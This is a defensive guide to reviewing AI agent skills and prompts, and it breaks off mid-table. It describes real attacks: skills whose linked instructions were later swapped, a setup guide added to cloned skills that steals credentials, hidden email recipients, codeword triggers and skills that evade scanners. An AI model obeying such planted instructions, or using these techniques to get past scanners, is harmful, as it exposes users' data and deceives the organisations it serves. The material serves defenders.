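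*Beyond Maliciousness* also requires a person to approve the change when a later scan lowers the severity of a finding, since a mistaken downgrade could conceal a real attack. Increases in severity normally take effect at once. An organisation can easily adopt the same rule for its own records.

Even a thorough audit may establish less than it seems to. The *Beyond Maliciousness* reviewers read every file in 140 skills drawn at random from those the automated scan rated benign, and they found no missed threats. This result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 2.1%. If 3 skills in 1,000 are malicious, a random sample of 140 unscanned skills would contain only 0.4 malicious ones on average, so reviewers would usually find none even if the scanner were useless.

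Xiong and Zhang's reviewers, by contrast, objected to about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The two results are compatible because *Beyond Maliciousness* looked for malicious intent, while Xiong and Zhang's reviewers objected to anything that deserved a closer look. They could object to a skill that stores a password carelessly even if it has no malicious intent, and a company may have good reason to reject it.

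The full procedure, with two readers and a test run, makes sense for skills that run code, handle passwords or reach many employees through a repository that staff often copy from. It is too much work to do for every prompt. A one-page prompt with no tools or settings needs no test environment, and two people can read it in a few minutes.

An audit covers only the files the auditors examined. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a test skill that passed every check before its makers swapped the content behind a link. An auditor who finds such a link should either save and examine the linked content or list it as unexamined.

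### Curated collections

Trail of Bits advises against using public marketplaces such as ClawHub and skills.sh for agents that handle sensitive work. It recommends that organisations build their own catalogues from trustworthy open-source collections, and gives its own collection, skills-curated, as an example.

On an open registry, a scanner has to catch attackers who can publish as often as they like. In a curated collection, an attacker must first persuade the person who decides what gets in. A curator who knows where a skill came from can also make sense of findings that a scanner could not interpret. For example, Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's official skills for Office files contain a script that forces another program to load extra code, a technique common in malware. The script's notes describe it as a workaround for restricted environments. If the same script came from an unknown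 publisher, that would be a good reason not to use it.

The word "curated" doesn't say how much checking took place. The Trail of Bits article recommends the company's collection without describing how it reviews the entries, so readers have to rely on the company's reputation or look for its procedure elsewhere. Before adopting any collection, an organisation should find out:

- who can add a skill, and whether a second person has to approve it
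- whether the curators read the files or only select skills that seem useful
- whether they store a fixed copy or link to a page that the publisher can change
- whether they review updates as well as first versions
- how they tell users when they remove something

A collection that only links to other people's repositories offers much less protection than one that stores reviewed copies, because the linked text can change after the link is added. The base rates discussed earlier come from open registries and don't cover curated collections. A collection whose curators read each file probably has fewer malicious skills, but how many fewer is unknown.

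For plain prompts, the most practical curated collection is probably an internal one, where someone reads each prompt and gives employees the approved copy. This also prevents employees from each finding a slightly different version on the web.

### Who gets Anthropic's scan

Some AI companies also scan third-party skills when a customer uploads them. Anthropic offers this only on Enterprise plans, according to *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*. When someone uploads or edits a third-party skill, Claude examines it, usually within two minutes, and returns "pass", "warn" or "fail". A failed skill stays blocked unless someone with the right permission allows it, and that approval covers only that version.

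Paying for an Enterprise plan doesn't mean that every skill gets a scan. Anthropic lists several exceptions:

- skills that were in the organisation before it switched scanning on
- skills that employees create with Claude
- skills that arrive through a connected MCP server (a service that supplies tools to the agent), and the servers themselves
- organisations that manage their own encryption keys, have Anthropic retain no data, or use the configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law

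The last exception is a problem because organisations with such strict data rules often have the most to lose from a skill that leaks data. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* says that skills uploaded through Anthropic's API are not scanned either, and directs developers to a review checklist and to pinning. An administrator who sees no warning on a skill should therefore first check that it was scanned.

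Anthropic says its scan looks for skills built to misuse their access, and that a pass does not guarantee that a skill is safe in other respects. The help page gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so a customer cannot calculate a likelihood ratio for the result. Anthropic also tells Enterprise customers that scanning does not replace its review checklist.

Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Claude's Team plan, for 2 to 150 people, includes the marketplace for skills and plugins but not the malware scan. An Enterprise plan requires at least 20 seats, so a company of ten would have to pay for twice as many seats as it needs. Novaknown contrasts this with Microsoft, which scans every extension in its VS Code marketplace for free.

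A small company can still run Cisco's open-source scanner or look up the public results on ClawHub and skills.sh, as long as it allows for their errors. Novaknown suggests having one person read each skill before colleagues can use it. For Claude Code, it also recommends a setting that stops skills from running shell commands. A skill that contains only writing advice works just as well with that setting on.

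## Deciding how long to wait after publication

A scan can miss a problem that a researcher or user finds days or weeks later, so an organisation benefits from waiting before it uses a new version. Software developers call this wait a cooldown, and many of their tools now enforce one. If a version has been public for a month and nobody has reported harm, that is some evidence in its favour, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether anyone could have noticed harm.

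### When silence counts as evidence

Time without complaints counts only if all of these are true:

- people used this exact version
- they could have noticed if it did harm
- they had somewhere to report it, and the reviewer can see the reports

Time since publication makes a prompt better tested only if people have used it. A download count doesn't prove that they have. Xiong and Zhang found that the median ClawHub skill had 515 downloads in June 2026, but scanners and mirrors may have made many of them. Using an earlier version doesn't test the current one, so the waiting period starts again with each update.

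Some attackers design the harm so that users won't notice it. Liu and colleagues found a skill with instructions for the agent to add an attacker's address as a hidden recipient of the user's emails, without asking permission or mentioning it. The emails still reached the right people, so users had no reason to complain, and months without complaints would have been almost no evidence that the skill was safe.

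A personal blog may give readers no way to report a problem with a prompt or see whether anyone else has. A lack of reported problems there is weak evidence that the prompt has none, even if it is popular.

### A model of waiting

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 prompts (2%) are malicious, and that each week people find and report half of the malicious ones that remain. On average, 10 are left after one week, 5 after two weeks and 1.25 after four. All 980 harmless prompts remain. A prompt with no reports after four weeks therefore has about a 0.13% chance (1.25 in 981.25) of being malicious.

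The general formula is:

chance of malice after a silent time t = p·S ÷ (p·S + 1 − p), where S = e^(−rt)

Here p is the base rate, r is the detection rate, and S is the share of malicious prompts that nobody has found by time t. Finding half of the remaining malicious prompts each week corresponds to an r of about 0.69 per week. If nobody wrongly reports harmless prompts, S is also the likelihood ratio, malicious to harmless, for a prompt with no reports by time t.

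The result depends heavily on how quickly people detect malicious prompts. If they need 13 weeks to find half of them, about 16 of the 20 are still undetected after four weeks. The chance that a remaining prompt is malicious is then about 1.6%, only slightly below the initial 2%.

Waiting also cannot remove the risk from attacks that nobody ever finds. If a fifth of the 20 malicious prompts are never found, the chance that a remaining prompt is malicious cannot fall below 4 in 984, or about 0.41%, however long the reviewer waits.

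| Time without reports | People find half each week | People find half every 13 weeks | People never find a fifth, and find half of the rest each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.0% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| 4 weeks | 0.13% | 1.6% | 0.51% |
| 13 weeks | Below 0.001% | 1.0% | 0.41% |
| 26 weeks | Below 0.001% | 0.51% | 0.41% |

No single waiting period suits every prompt, because the wait depends on how quickly people find malicious ones. If they find half of the remaining malicious prompts each week, the odds that an unflagged prompt is malicious fall to a tenth in a little over three weeks. If finding half takes 13 weeks, the same drop takes about 43 weeks. These discovery rates are illustrative, not measured.

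The number of users affects the detection rate. If problems are found only by users, the rate is roughly the number of users per week multiplied by the chance that any one of them notices and reports harm. Suppose that chance is 1 in 1,000. With 200 users a week, users would report half of the malicious versions within about three and a half weeks. With five users a week, that would take more than two and a half years.

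### How long attacks have stayed hidden

The best-known argument for a short wait comes from ordinary software. In *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025), William Woodruff reviewed ten attacks on software packages and found that in eight of them, attackers had less than a week to reach users. He concluded that a seven-day wait would have kept the vast majority of the attacks from reaching users, but called the ten cases a "very small sample set". If an undetected attack is equally likely to be found on any given day, finding eight in ten within a week implies finding half within about three days.

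Some attacks were discovered much faster. The malicious axios versions stayed available for about three hours, and the packages in another npm attack, s1ngularity, for about four. A 12-hour wait would have blocked both, according to Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026).

Others lasted far longer. The backdoored version of xz was public for about five weeks. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious Python packages, cites one that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, by which time it had 37,100 downloads.

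*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes 219 malicious PyPI packages that its researchers found and reported. They were downloaded 39,420 times in three months, or about 180 times each. Many of those downloads could be automatic, since Tenable's harmless test packages on npm got nearly as many per version. A package can therefore look moderately popular even if it has hardly any users who could notice harm.

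Detection also appears to be slow for skills. Liu and colleagues describe a "three-month undetected window" before they reported the 157 malicious skills in their study. The window could hardly have been longer, because the skill format was only about three months old when they collected their data. The registries had removed 147 of the skills by the time the researchers submitted their paper, and removed the other ten later. Without the study, some might have stayed up much longer.

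Woodruff's ten cases probably understate how long detection takes, because they include only attacks that had already become known. The 157 skills probably overstate it, because Liu and colleagues searched skills that were still available and so missed any that the registries had already removed. The typical detection time for malicious skills is probably between three days and three months, a range too wide to support a precise waiting period.

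None of these figures covers honest mistakes. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first release of a vulnerable npm package version and publication of the vulnerability. Waiting a few weeks does almost nothing to reveal such flaws, so a reviewer worried about careless code has to examine the code.

### Why prompts may need longer waits than packages

Axios is so widely used that a malicious version reached many computers and scanners almost at once. Skills spread much more slowly, so Seddik concluded that reviewers have "weeks rather than hours" to act. But slow uptake also means that a first week without reported problems is much weaker evidence of safety for a skill than for a popular package.

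Prompts also get less scrutiny. Security companies regularly scan npm and PyPI and report what they find. Some now examine skills too, but ClawHub's catalogue grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days in the spring of 2026. Xiong and Zhang point out that if a registry grows while its review capacity stays the same, reviewers can carefully inspect a smaller share of its listings.

Harmful software often leaves traces, such as an unexpected network connection or a slow computer. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes a company where an AI coding agent updated a project's dependencies and brought in a malicious version of the Python package LiteLLM. Nobody had asked for that version, and the company's monitoring missed it. Unusual system load revealed the infection.

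A prompt that works through wording alone may leave no such trace. If it contains an instruction to favour one supplier in every comparison, the answers may look reasonable and the computer will run normally. Liu and colleagues also found two skills that did nothing harmful until they received a codeword, so anyone who used them without it could truthfully say that they worked.

These problems affect plain prompts as much as skills, and plain prompts are even less likely to have a public page where users report issues. But a plain prompt is usually short enough to read in full, and reading it is a better use of time than waiting for other people to review it.

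### Waiting periods in software tools

The update tool Renovate introduced a delay in 2019, mainly to protect projects from releases that their authors soon withdrew. Since 2025, developers of other tools have added delays for security reasons. Notes by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) list the package managers that now offer them:

- pnpm and Yarn, from September 2025
- Bun, from October 2025
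- Deno and uv, from December 2025
- pip, from January 2026, at first only with a fixed cut-off date
- npm, from February 2026

GitHub's Dependabot proposes updates to the packages a project uses. GitHub added an optional delay in July 2025, and since July 2026 Dependabot has by default waited three days after a new version is published. It still proposes security fixes immediately.

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined how developers used the cooldown option before it became the default. By the end of April 2026, 135 of 1,462 popular repositories had adopted it. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could identify one. In 43 cases, developers were responding to a warning from a tool that checks configuration files.

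Of the 244 settings with a general delay, 157 (64.3%) used seven days, and the rest ranged from 2 to 42 days. Six settings later rose from three or four days to seven, and none fell. Three repositories temporarily removed the setting while they investigated why Dependabot wasn't proposing updates, but none removed it permanently.

The popularity of seven days doesn't show that it is the best period, because many developers may have accepted the number a tool recommended. Tanaka and colleagues say their study does not establish either seven days or GitHub's default of three as optimal.

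In one repository in the study, the waiting period for Dependabot updates had no effect because the settings file contained "default: 4" instead of "default-days: 4". An organisation that sets a waiting period should test it by requesting a version that is too new and checking that the tool blocks it.

### What skill installers offer

Waiting periods were still uncommon for skills as of June 2026, according to *skills registry threat models* (2026). In most skill registries, agents can install a new version as soon as the publisher uploads it, so people learn that a version is malicious only after someone has installed it. Automatic updates are also common and usually don't ask for the user's approval again, even if the new version requests an additional password.

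ClawHub can hold or quarantine a release, as OpenClaw's *API and trust* explains, but only after a person or scanner has raised a concern. Unlike a waiting period, this does not delay a malicious skill that passes the first scan.

Organisations can still get some protection from their existing package managers. Many skills install packages from npm, PyPI or elsewhere, and a waiting period in the package manager can cover those packages even if the skill itself is new. It doesn't cover the skill's instructions or files that the skill downloads directly from a website.

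For the skill itself, an organisation will usually have to manage the wait by hand:

1. Save the exact version and note the date when the wait begins.
2. Switch off automatic updates, and prevent agents from installing skills on their own.
3. When the period ends, search for warnings both on the registry and elsewhere, and run the scanner again.
4. If nothing has turned up, approve the saved copy, not whatever version the registry now offers.

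The wait should start from the date the registry published the version or the date the organisation saved its copy, not from a date in the file or its Git history, because the author can set those dates.

### Objections to waiting

Some people consider waiting unfair. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Cal Paterson argues that a cooldown works only because people who haven't set one install new versions first and suffer the consequences, as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". If everybody waited, no early victims would reveal an attack, and all users would be exposed to it later.

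In a Lobsters discussion of Paterson's article, Woodruff replied that scanning companies, not victims, had detected recent attacks such as the one on LiteLLM. People were harmed, but the discovery didn't depend on it. A commenter in another Lobsters thread, *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, says these companies have a commercial reason to look early because each discovery brings publicity. Phased rollouts would still send a new version to a few users before the rest.

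Researchers, not victims, also found the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues reported, which supports Woodruff's point. But the search came months after the first skills appeared, so an organisation that relies on scanning companies alone may wait a long time. It can avoid free-riding by reading the skill during the waiting period and reporting any problem it finds.

Waiting can also delay a security fix. Willison acknowledges that every hour without the fix gives attackers another hour to exploit the flaw, and recommends watching security advisories closely. Dependabot exempts security updates from the delay, so an attacker could avoid it by labeling a malicious release as a fix. Woodruff notes that a maintainer has to approve a GitHub security advisory, but a thief with full control of the maintainer's account could approve one too.

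A publisher can call any new skill version an "urgent security fix", so the label alone shouldn't end the waiting period. Someone can compare the new version with the old one the same day and approve it early if the changes are small and clearly fix the problem. If nobody has time to do this, the organisation can stop using the skill until someone does. Plain prompts seldom need urgent fixes, so waiting usually does little harm.

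The most serious objection to waiting is that attacks can outlast the wait. Sonatype, a security company, argues in *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* that age is a poor substitute for knowing what a release contains. An attacker can publish code that behaves normally for a month. Sonatype has an interest in this argument because it sells a product that inspects new releases, but Datadog, which recommends waiting, also expects some attackers to delay their malware as waiting periods become more common.

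A commenter on Woodruff's article made the related criticism that the ten attacks took place before many people used waiting periods, so they can't show how well the defence will work once attackers plan around it. Woodruff agreed that the figure described the past and said that all defences weaken over time. But attackers already had good reason to stay hidden as long as possible, and Woodruff would have considered even half the measured benefit worthwhile.

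Woodruff's case for waiting is convincing as long as nobody treats a completed wait as proof of safety. Even Sonatype calls a short wait a reasonable safety net. Waiting has few drawbacks and stops many attacks that spread quickly and attract attention. It is much less effective against attacks designed to lie dormant, which people may never find.

Reading a prompt can close part of that gap. An instruction to act only after a certain date, or when a codeword appears, is in the text from the first day, so a careful reader can find it before it takes effect. Neither reading nor waiting protects against content that a skill fetches later from an outside address.

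### Setting the period

A sensible waiting period depends on how many people have used or examined the version and could have reported a problem, and on how serious the consequences would be if it turned out to be malicious. The periods below are judgements informed by the evidence above, and they assume that somebody in the organisation also reads the prompt.

| What the prompt can do | Many people use and examine this version | There is little sign of use or review |
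|---|---|---|
| Produce text that a person checks before using it | No wait | No wait |
| Load automatically, or read internal files | 7 days | 4 weeks |
| Run code, use passwords or handle customer data | 4 weeks | No wait is long enough by itself, so audit it or find an alternative |

A seven-day wait matches common practice for software packages and would have avoided eight of Woodruff's ten attacks. It is reasonable for a widely used prompt that can't do great damage. A four-week wait allows for slower detection. For example, if people find half of the remaining malicious skills of a certain kind every eight days, waiting four weeks cuts the odds that a skill of that kind is malicious to less than a tenth of what they were at publication.

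A four-week wait is less useful for a little-used prompt. If people need 13 weeks to find half of such attacks, the wait lowers a 2% chance of malice only to about 1.6%. It still gives security companies time to expose a large campaign that includes the prompt, but the decision should depend mainly on what the reader finds in the file. For a little-used skill that handles passwords, even half a year without a reported problem would leave the chance at about 0.5%. The organisation would probably learn more by having two people read the file carefully for an hour.

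## Rechecking a prompt when it changes

Findings from an audit or a waiting period apply to one version of a prompt. The publisher can change the text the next day, and someone else may control a page or package the prompt depends on. Pinning, which means using one exact version identified by its hash, prevents only some of these changes.

| What can change | Example | Does pinning the prompt help? |
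|---|---|---|
| The prompt's text or files | An attacker added a harmful setup guide to cloned Paperclip skills | Yes, if the hash covers every file |
| A page the prompt links to | The security firm AIR replaced the page behind a skill's link | No |
| Data the prompt fetches at each use | The publisher of money-radar could change which financial products it recommended | No |
| A package or tool the prompt uses | A new version of postmark-mcp secretly copied users' emails | Only if the organisation pins the package too |
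| The owner of the account, repository or web domain | A thief or buyer takes over from the publisher | It keeps out the new owner's versions, but not changes to pages they control |

The organisation can also raise the risk by giving the agent more access. If a reviewer approved a prompt for an agent with no network access, somebody should review the prompt again before the organisation connects the agent to a network or a mailbox.

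### AIR's experiment with a replaceable page

In 2026 AIR tested whether a skill could pass review and later turn harmful without any change to its own files. Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo published the results on 22 June. Hoppe reports that they said the preparation took less than an hour. Their skill, brand-landingpage, interviewed users about their brand and then built a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool.

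AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub repository that serves as a marketplace, with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. According to The Hacker News (2026), the skill was accepted after a few days, which made it appear to have the repository's stars. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

The skill passed every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those the skills.sh registry uses. These tools examine the files in a skill's folder, and this folder contained no harmful code. SKILL.md had instructions near the top to treat Stitch's online documentation "as the ground truth", to install the software if it was missing and to avoid bothering the user with the details, and it had two links to the documentation at the bottom. Hoppe points out that an honest author could have written the same instructions for a new tool.

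However, the links led to a domain that AIR owned and whose name suggested Stitch. At first, visitors found the genuine Stitch documentation there. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR used these messages to count the agents it had reached, and reported about 26,000, including some on corporate accounts.

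SKILL.md stayed the same throughout, so its hash would still have matched on the day of the attack. A waiting period could also have ended before AIR changed the page.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The marketplace repository accepted the skill | Hoppe found the pull request, the review and the file, which was still there in September |
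| The skill's links led to the wrong domain | Hoppe read them in the file |
| Scanners can miss instructions behind a link | The Hacker News says others have demonstrated this independently |
| The skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts | AIR alone |
| AIR could have taken full control of every agent | AIR alone |

*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the figure of 26,000 but attributes it to AIR, so it is not independent confirmation. AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace and stood to benefit from a large number. If the number is right, it shows more than a download count would, because each agent must have opened the page and run the script.

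A reviewer can find the right address for Stitch in a minute by starting from Google's own site. Anthropic advises organisations to make this check for every outside link in a skill. Hoppe writes that anyone who doesn't already know where Google hosts Stitch has no chance of noticing the false link, which may be true of a user in a hurry.

### Paperclip clones that were clean for six days

In July 2026 a real attacker changed the skill files themselves. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign to a GitHub account named karli-paperclip. On 2 July the attacker created a GitHub organisation with a name similar to that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied the tool's whole repository there, including the skills. By 5 July the copied skills, still identical to the originals, had appeared on skills.sh, which belongs to the web company Vercel.

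On 11 July the attacker added the same setup guide in seven places. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, but they directed the agent to the guide whenever it needed to install Paperclip. The guide contained a command that downloaded and ran a program from the attacker's server. On a Mac or Linux computer, the program checked 127 locations for passwords, keys and other private settings. Some skills contained no harmful command but referred the agent to another skill that did.

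Zenity's researchers noticed the skills late on 1 August. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. By then, the malicious version had been public for 22 days.

The same attacker also put two packages with similar malware on PyPI. Other people found the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. One attacker's results can't establish a general detection rate, and the PyPI packages carried the malware in their own files, which probably made it easier to find. But the difference between hours and weeks is one more reason to wait longer for skills than for packages.

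A waiting period would have protected only people who kept the copy they started with. Suppose two organisations found the skills on 5 July and each waited seven days. The one that saved the files on 5 July would have approved a clean copy on 12 July. The one that waited to download them until 12 July would have received the malicious version, which had appeared in the registry the day before.

### What the 1.7 million installs measure

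By 2 August, installation counts for the whole Paperclip family totaled more than 1.7 million. Zenity warns that the counts do not represent unique users and that the number of victims is unknown.

Each installation probably appears in the total several times. On 11 July the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and the six skills together showed 46,600, almost exactly six times as many, most likely because most people or programs installed all six at once. If that pattern continued, the total of 1.7 million represents about 280,000 installations of the set. Several of the skills have counts near 300,000 in Zenity's screenshots, which fits this estimate.

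The number of people was probably much smaller still, because an automated system may reinstall the same skills for every job. The attacker may also have inflated the counts, as Silverfort's researchers did on ClawHub, although Zenity reports no evidence that the attacker did so. One skill already showed 2,264 installs on 5 July, when the organisation behind it was three days old.

Not every installation caused harm, either. Some took place before 11 July, while the skills were still clean, and the later versions were dangerous only if an agent followed the setup guide or ran the altered software. Zenity advises treating a computer as compromised if the malicious code ran on it, and investigating if the skill was only present. The 1.7 million figure shows that the skills were prominent on the registry, but it can't be used to work out how many thefts occurred.

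TechRadar reports that Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, as well as hundreds of empty package names that someone seemed to be holding for later attacks. An empty listing can pass a scan and age for months before anyone adds content, which is another reason to measure the age of each version instead of the listing.

### money-radar: recommendations under the publisher's control

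One of the five malicious skills that Unit 42 reported to ClawHub, money-radar, let its publisher keep control of the advice it gave. It compared banks, brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Each time someone used it, the agent first downloaded a list of about 60 products from an outside server. Each product had a referral link that tracked the customer for the publisher's profit, and the skill instructed the agent to always use those links.

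The publisher could edit the list to change what the agent recommended to everyone who had installed the skill. Users would see what looked like expert advice and have no sign that anything had changed. Pinning would not have helped, because the hash would cover the instruction to download the list but not the list itself.

A legitimate comparison skill may need fresh data too, since interest rates and fees change. Rejecting every skill that downloads data would be excessive, but a reviewer can ask who chooses the data and who profits from the choice. The publisher of money-radar both chose the data and profited from the choice, which is enough reason not to rely on the skill for financial advice.

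### postmark-mcp: one added line

The npm package postmark-mcp was an MCP server that let AI assistants send email through the delivery service Postmark. Although it was software and not a prompt, skills and plain prompts can depend on such tools, often without naming a version.

Koi, which discovered the attack, found that the publisher had copied Postmark's official code and released 15 versions that worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which sent a hidden copy of every email to the publisher's address.

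The Hacker News (2025) reports that the publisher uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version on 17 September. Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before turning malicious, which can happen, but these dates suggest a much shorter clean period here. Fifteen releases in two days are weak evidence that a package is safe, because hardly anyone had time to use them.

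The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi estimated that the attack affected about 300 organisations, assuming that the package had 1,500 downloads a week and that a fifth of these were in active use. But the package had only 1,643 downloads in total. If each of its 16 versions drew as much automatic traffic as the harmless packages in Tenable's tests, automatic traffic alone would have produced about 2,200 downloads, so there may have been very few real users. Any real user could still have lost passwords, invoices and private messages.

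The package should have failed an identity check before it turned malicious. Postmark had never published its MCP server on npm, and the company's documentation lists its official tools. Comparing version 1.0.16 with the previous one would also have exposed the attack, because the only change was a line that added a hidden recipient. A seven-day wait might have been too short, because the public warning in a vulnerability database, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious release.

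### A procedure for keeping an approved version

These cases call for more than a hash. An organisation can keep control of a prompt after approval by taking the following steps:

1. Save the complete prompt in a place that neither the publisher nor the agent can edit.
2. Record a hash of every file, and check the hashes whenever the agent loads the prompt.
3. Refuse instructions that the prompt fetches at run time, or approve them separately.
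4. Pin the packages and tools that the prompt uses.
5. Compare every update with the approved version, and restart the waiting period.
6. Repeat the source check if the owner changes.

The hashes have to cover the whole folder, because a hash of SKILL.md alone would not reveal a change to a script or setup guide that the file mentions. Checking them only at installation is not enough, since an automatic update or another program could alter the files later.

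For a plain prompt, one saved file and one hash are enough unless an application fetches the text by name. In that case, the developers should have the application request an exact version or read the saved copy.

### Instructions and data fetched at run time

The safest way to handle a linked page of instructions is to read it, save a copy in the prompt's folder and change the link to point to that copy. In AIR's experiment, an early copy would have preserved the genuine Stitch documentation. If the page changes too often for this, someone has to approve each new version before the agent can read it. If nobody has time, the organisation should refuse the prompt or remove the part that needs the page.

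Technical limits should support the rule, because an agent may follow any link it can reach. An administrator can allow connections only to approved addresses. This protects less than a saved copy, because the owner of an approved server can still change what is on it. A reviewer who had mistaken AIR's domain for Google's would have approved it, and the restriction would not have blocked the replaced page.

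Unit 42 recommends watching a skill's outside connections and comparing them with its documentation, which can reveal a server the publisher never mentioned. This check would have been less useful for money-radar, whose SKILL.md file named the server.

Fetched data needs a different test from fetched instructions. Exchange rates from a central bank are unlikely to cause harm if the agent uses them only as numbers. A list of recommended products deserves as much suspicion as the publisher's own advice, even if it comes as a plain data file. The agent should not be able to run commands it finds in either kind of data.

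Plain prompts carry the same risk when the assistant can browse the web. In a chat window without browsing, a link does nothing until a person opens it.

### Reviewing an update

The reviewer should compare an update with the last version that somebody read in full. Comparing it only with the previous release would let an attacker spread a harmful change over several small updates, each of which looks harmless.

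New files, web addresses and packages deserve attention first, followed by any change in what the agent may do without asking. The publisher's summary can help a reader navigate the update, but it is not evidence of what changed.

A small edit can change the effect of older lines, so a short prompt is worth rereading in full after checking the differences. If AIR had first published its skill with Google's real address and switched to its own in an update, the comparison would have shown a different link at the bottom of the file. The instruction that made the link dangerous was at the top and would not have appeared among the changes.

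Each update restarts the waiting period, so if a publisher releases updates every few days, the wait for the latest version may never end. The organisation can choose one version and stay with it until its waiting period is over, unless a later release corrects a problem that matters to its users. When an update changes most of the text, comparing it with the previous version is of little use, and the reviewer should treat the update as a new prompt.

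### When the owner changes

A change of owner doesn't alter a saved copy, so the organisation can usually keep using it. But the new owner hasn't earned the old owner's reputation, so the reviewer should judge their first release as the work of a new author.

A prompt that still fetches something from the old owner's website is more urgent, because whoever takes over the domain can change what the agent receives even if the organisation never installs another update. The administrator should block the domain until a reviewer finds out who controls it.

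Publishers don't always announce a transfer of control, so somebody should check at each update whether the publishing account, maintainers, contact address or owners of linked domains have changed. Prompts that handle sensitive data should perhaps also get this check every three months. Control can also move gradually, as it did with xz, so a new person who has taken over releases deserves the same check even if the account name hasn't changed.

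If the old owner confirms the transfer through a channel they have used for years, the organisation can begin to assess the new owner. Without an explanation, it should keep its saved copy and decline updates.

### Corrections that a pinned copy misses

Pinning blocks corrections as well as attacks. Seddik found that most copied skills already miss later edits at their source. A company that pins every prompt and never reviews an update will keep using prompts with known mistakes.

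An organisation may also keep using a version that turns out to be malicious. For example, when the publisher of postmark-mcp deleted it from npm, the installed copies remained. The organisation therefore needs a list of where it uses each approved version, and a named person who watches for warnings about those versions.

For urgent fixes, a reasonable rule is to suspend the prompt at once and approve the update early only if all of these are true:

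- The flaw affects the version in use and could cause harm in the way the organisation uses it.
- Someone independent of the publisher has confirmed the flaw, or the reviewer can see it in the saved copy.
- Two people have read every changed line and agree that each change is necessary for the fix.
- The update adds no new address, package or permission.

The last condition will sometimes delay a legitimate fix that needs a new package, but because the prompt is already suspended, the delay is only an inconvenience.

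When a publisher combines a fix with other changes, someone in the organisation can often copy just the fix into the saved version. This is much easier with a prompt than with most software because the fix may be a single sentence. The edited copy needs its own hash and a note of the changes.

### A timeline for one update

A hypothetical consulting firm uses a popular skill, pinned to version 2.3, to turn internal project notes into weekly reports. The skill contains no scripts and reads only those notes, so the firm has set a seven-day waiting period.

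| Day | What the publisher does | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Releases version 2.4 | Keeps using 2.3, saves a copy of 2.4 and starts the waiting period |
| 1 | | Compares the two versions and finds 14 changed lines, including a link to a new formatting guide |
| 2 | | Reads the guide, saves it in the folder, replaces the link and records the new hashes |
| 4 | Releases version 2.5 with a new style of chart | Decides that it doesn't need the chart and stays with 2.4 |
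| 7 | | Searches for warnings, checks that the publisher is the same and scans the saved copy again |
| 8 | | Tries 2.4 on old notes, switches to it and keeps 2.3 in case of problems |

The firm's own edit on day 2 doesn't restart the wait, because the publisher's text has been public since day 0 and the firm made the only change. If the firm had chosen version 2.5 on day 4, the wait would have restarted and lasted until day 11.

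Suppose that on day 4 a researcher reports that version 2.3 can copy confidential comments into the finished reports. Version 2.5 fixes this with one new sentence, but it also contains the new chart style. The firm suspends the skill that afternoon. Two people read the changes, and one adds the sentence to the saved copy of 2.3. They test the edited copy on notes with fake confidential comments, record its hash and restore the skill on day 5. They leave the new chart style for the next ordinary review.

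## Handling attackers who publish in waves

A wave is a batch of malicious prompts from one attacker, who often spreads them over several accounts and publishes further batches after removals. The attack can succeed even if most of a batch is removed, as long as a few prompts stay up long enough to reach users. A reviewer who checks prompts one at a time may not notice that a prompt belongs to a wave. But prompts made in bulk tend to share text, servers or accounts, so finding one can lead a reviewer to the rest.

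### ClawHavoc, January and February 2026

ClawHavoc, the campaign behind most of the malicious skills on ClawHub in early February, began with just 28 skills, which OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) dates to 27 to 29 January. The earliest, polymarket-traiding-bot, posed as a tool for the prediction market Polymarket. Its instructions required users to first download another program, which was malware.

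A much larger batch followed between 31 January and 2 February. OpenSourceMalware counted 386 skills from seven accounts, 354 of them from hightower6eu. This account republished the same few skills under names with random endings, including 28 copies of an "auto-updater" (such as auto-updater-161ks and auto-updater-2yq87). Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), which exposed the campaign on 1 February, lists all 335 of the campaign's skills under just 15 headings.

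A day later, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported on 314 skills from hightower6eu, all malicious. No antivirus engine had flagged one of them, "Yahoo Finance", because it contained almost no code and the harm was in its instructions to download a program.

ClawHub began removing skills, but the attackers kept publishing. On 3 February it took down the fake "clawhub" tool that Snyk had found the day before. Later that day a Snyk engineer found the tool back on the registry as "clawdhub1", with nearly 100 installs, according to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*. Snyk attributes both versions to the account zaycv, so removing the first apparently did not stop the publisher from uploading another.

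### Why the totals are 341, 824 and 1,184

The largest of the three published totals, 1,184, isn't the latest, so the totals don't show steady growth. It comes from *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by the Chinese security company Antiy.

| Total | As of | What it covers |
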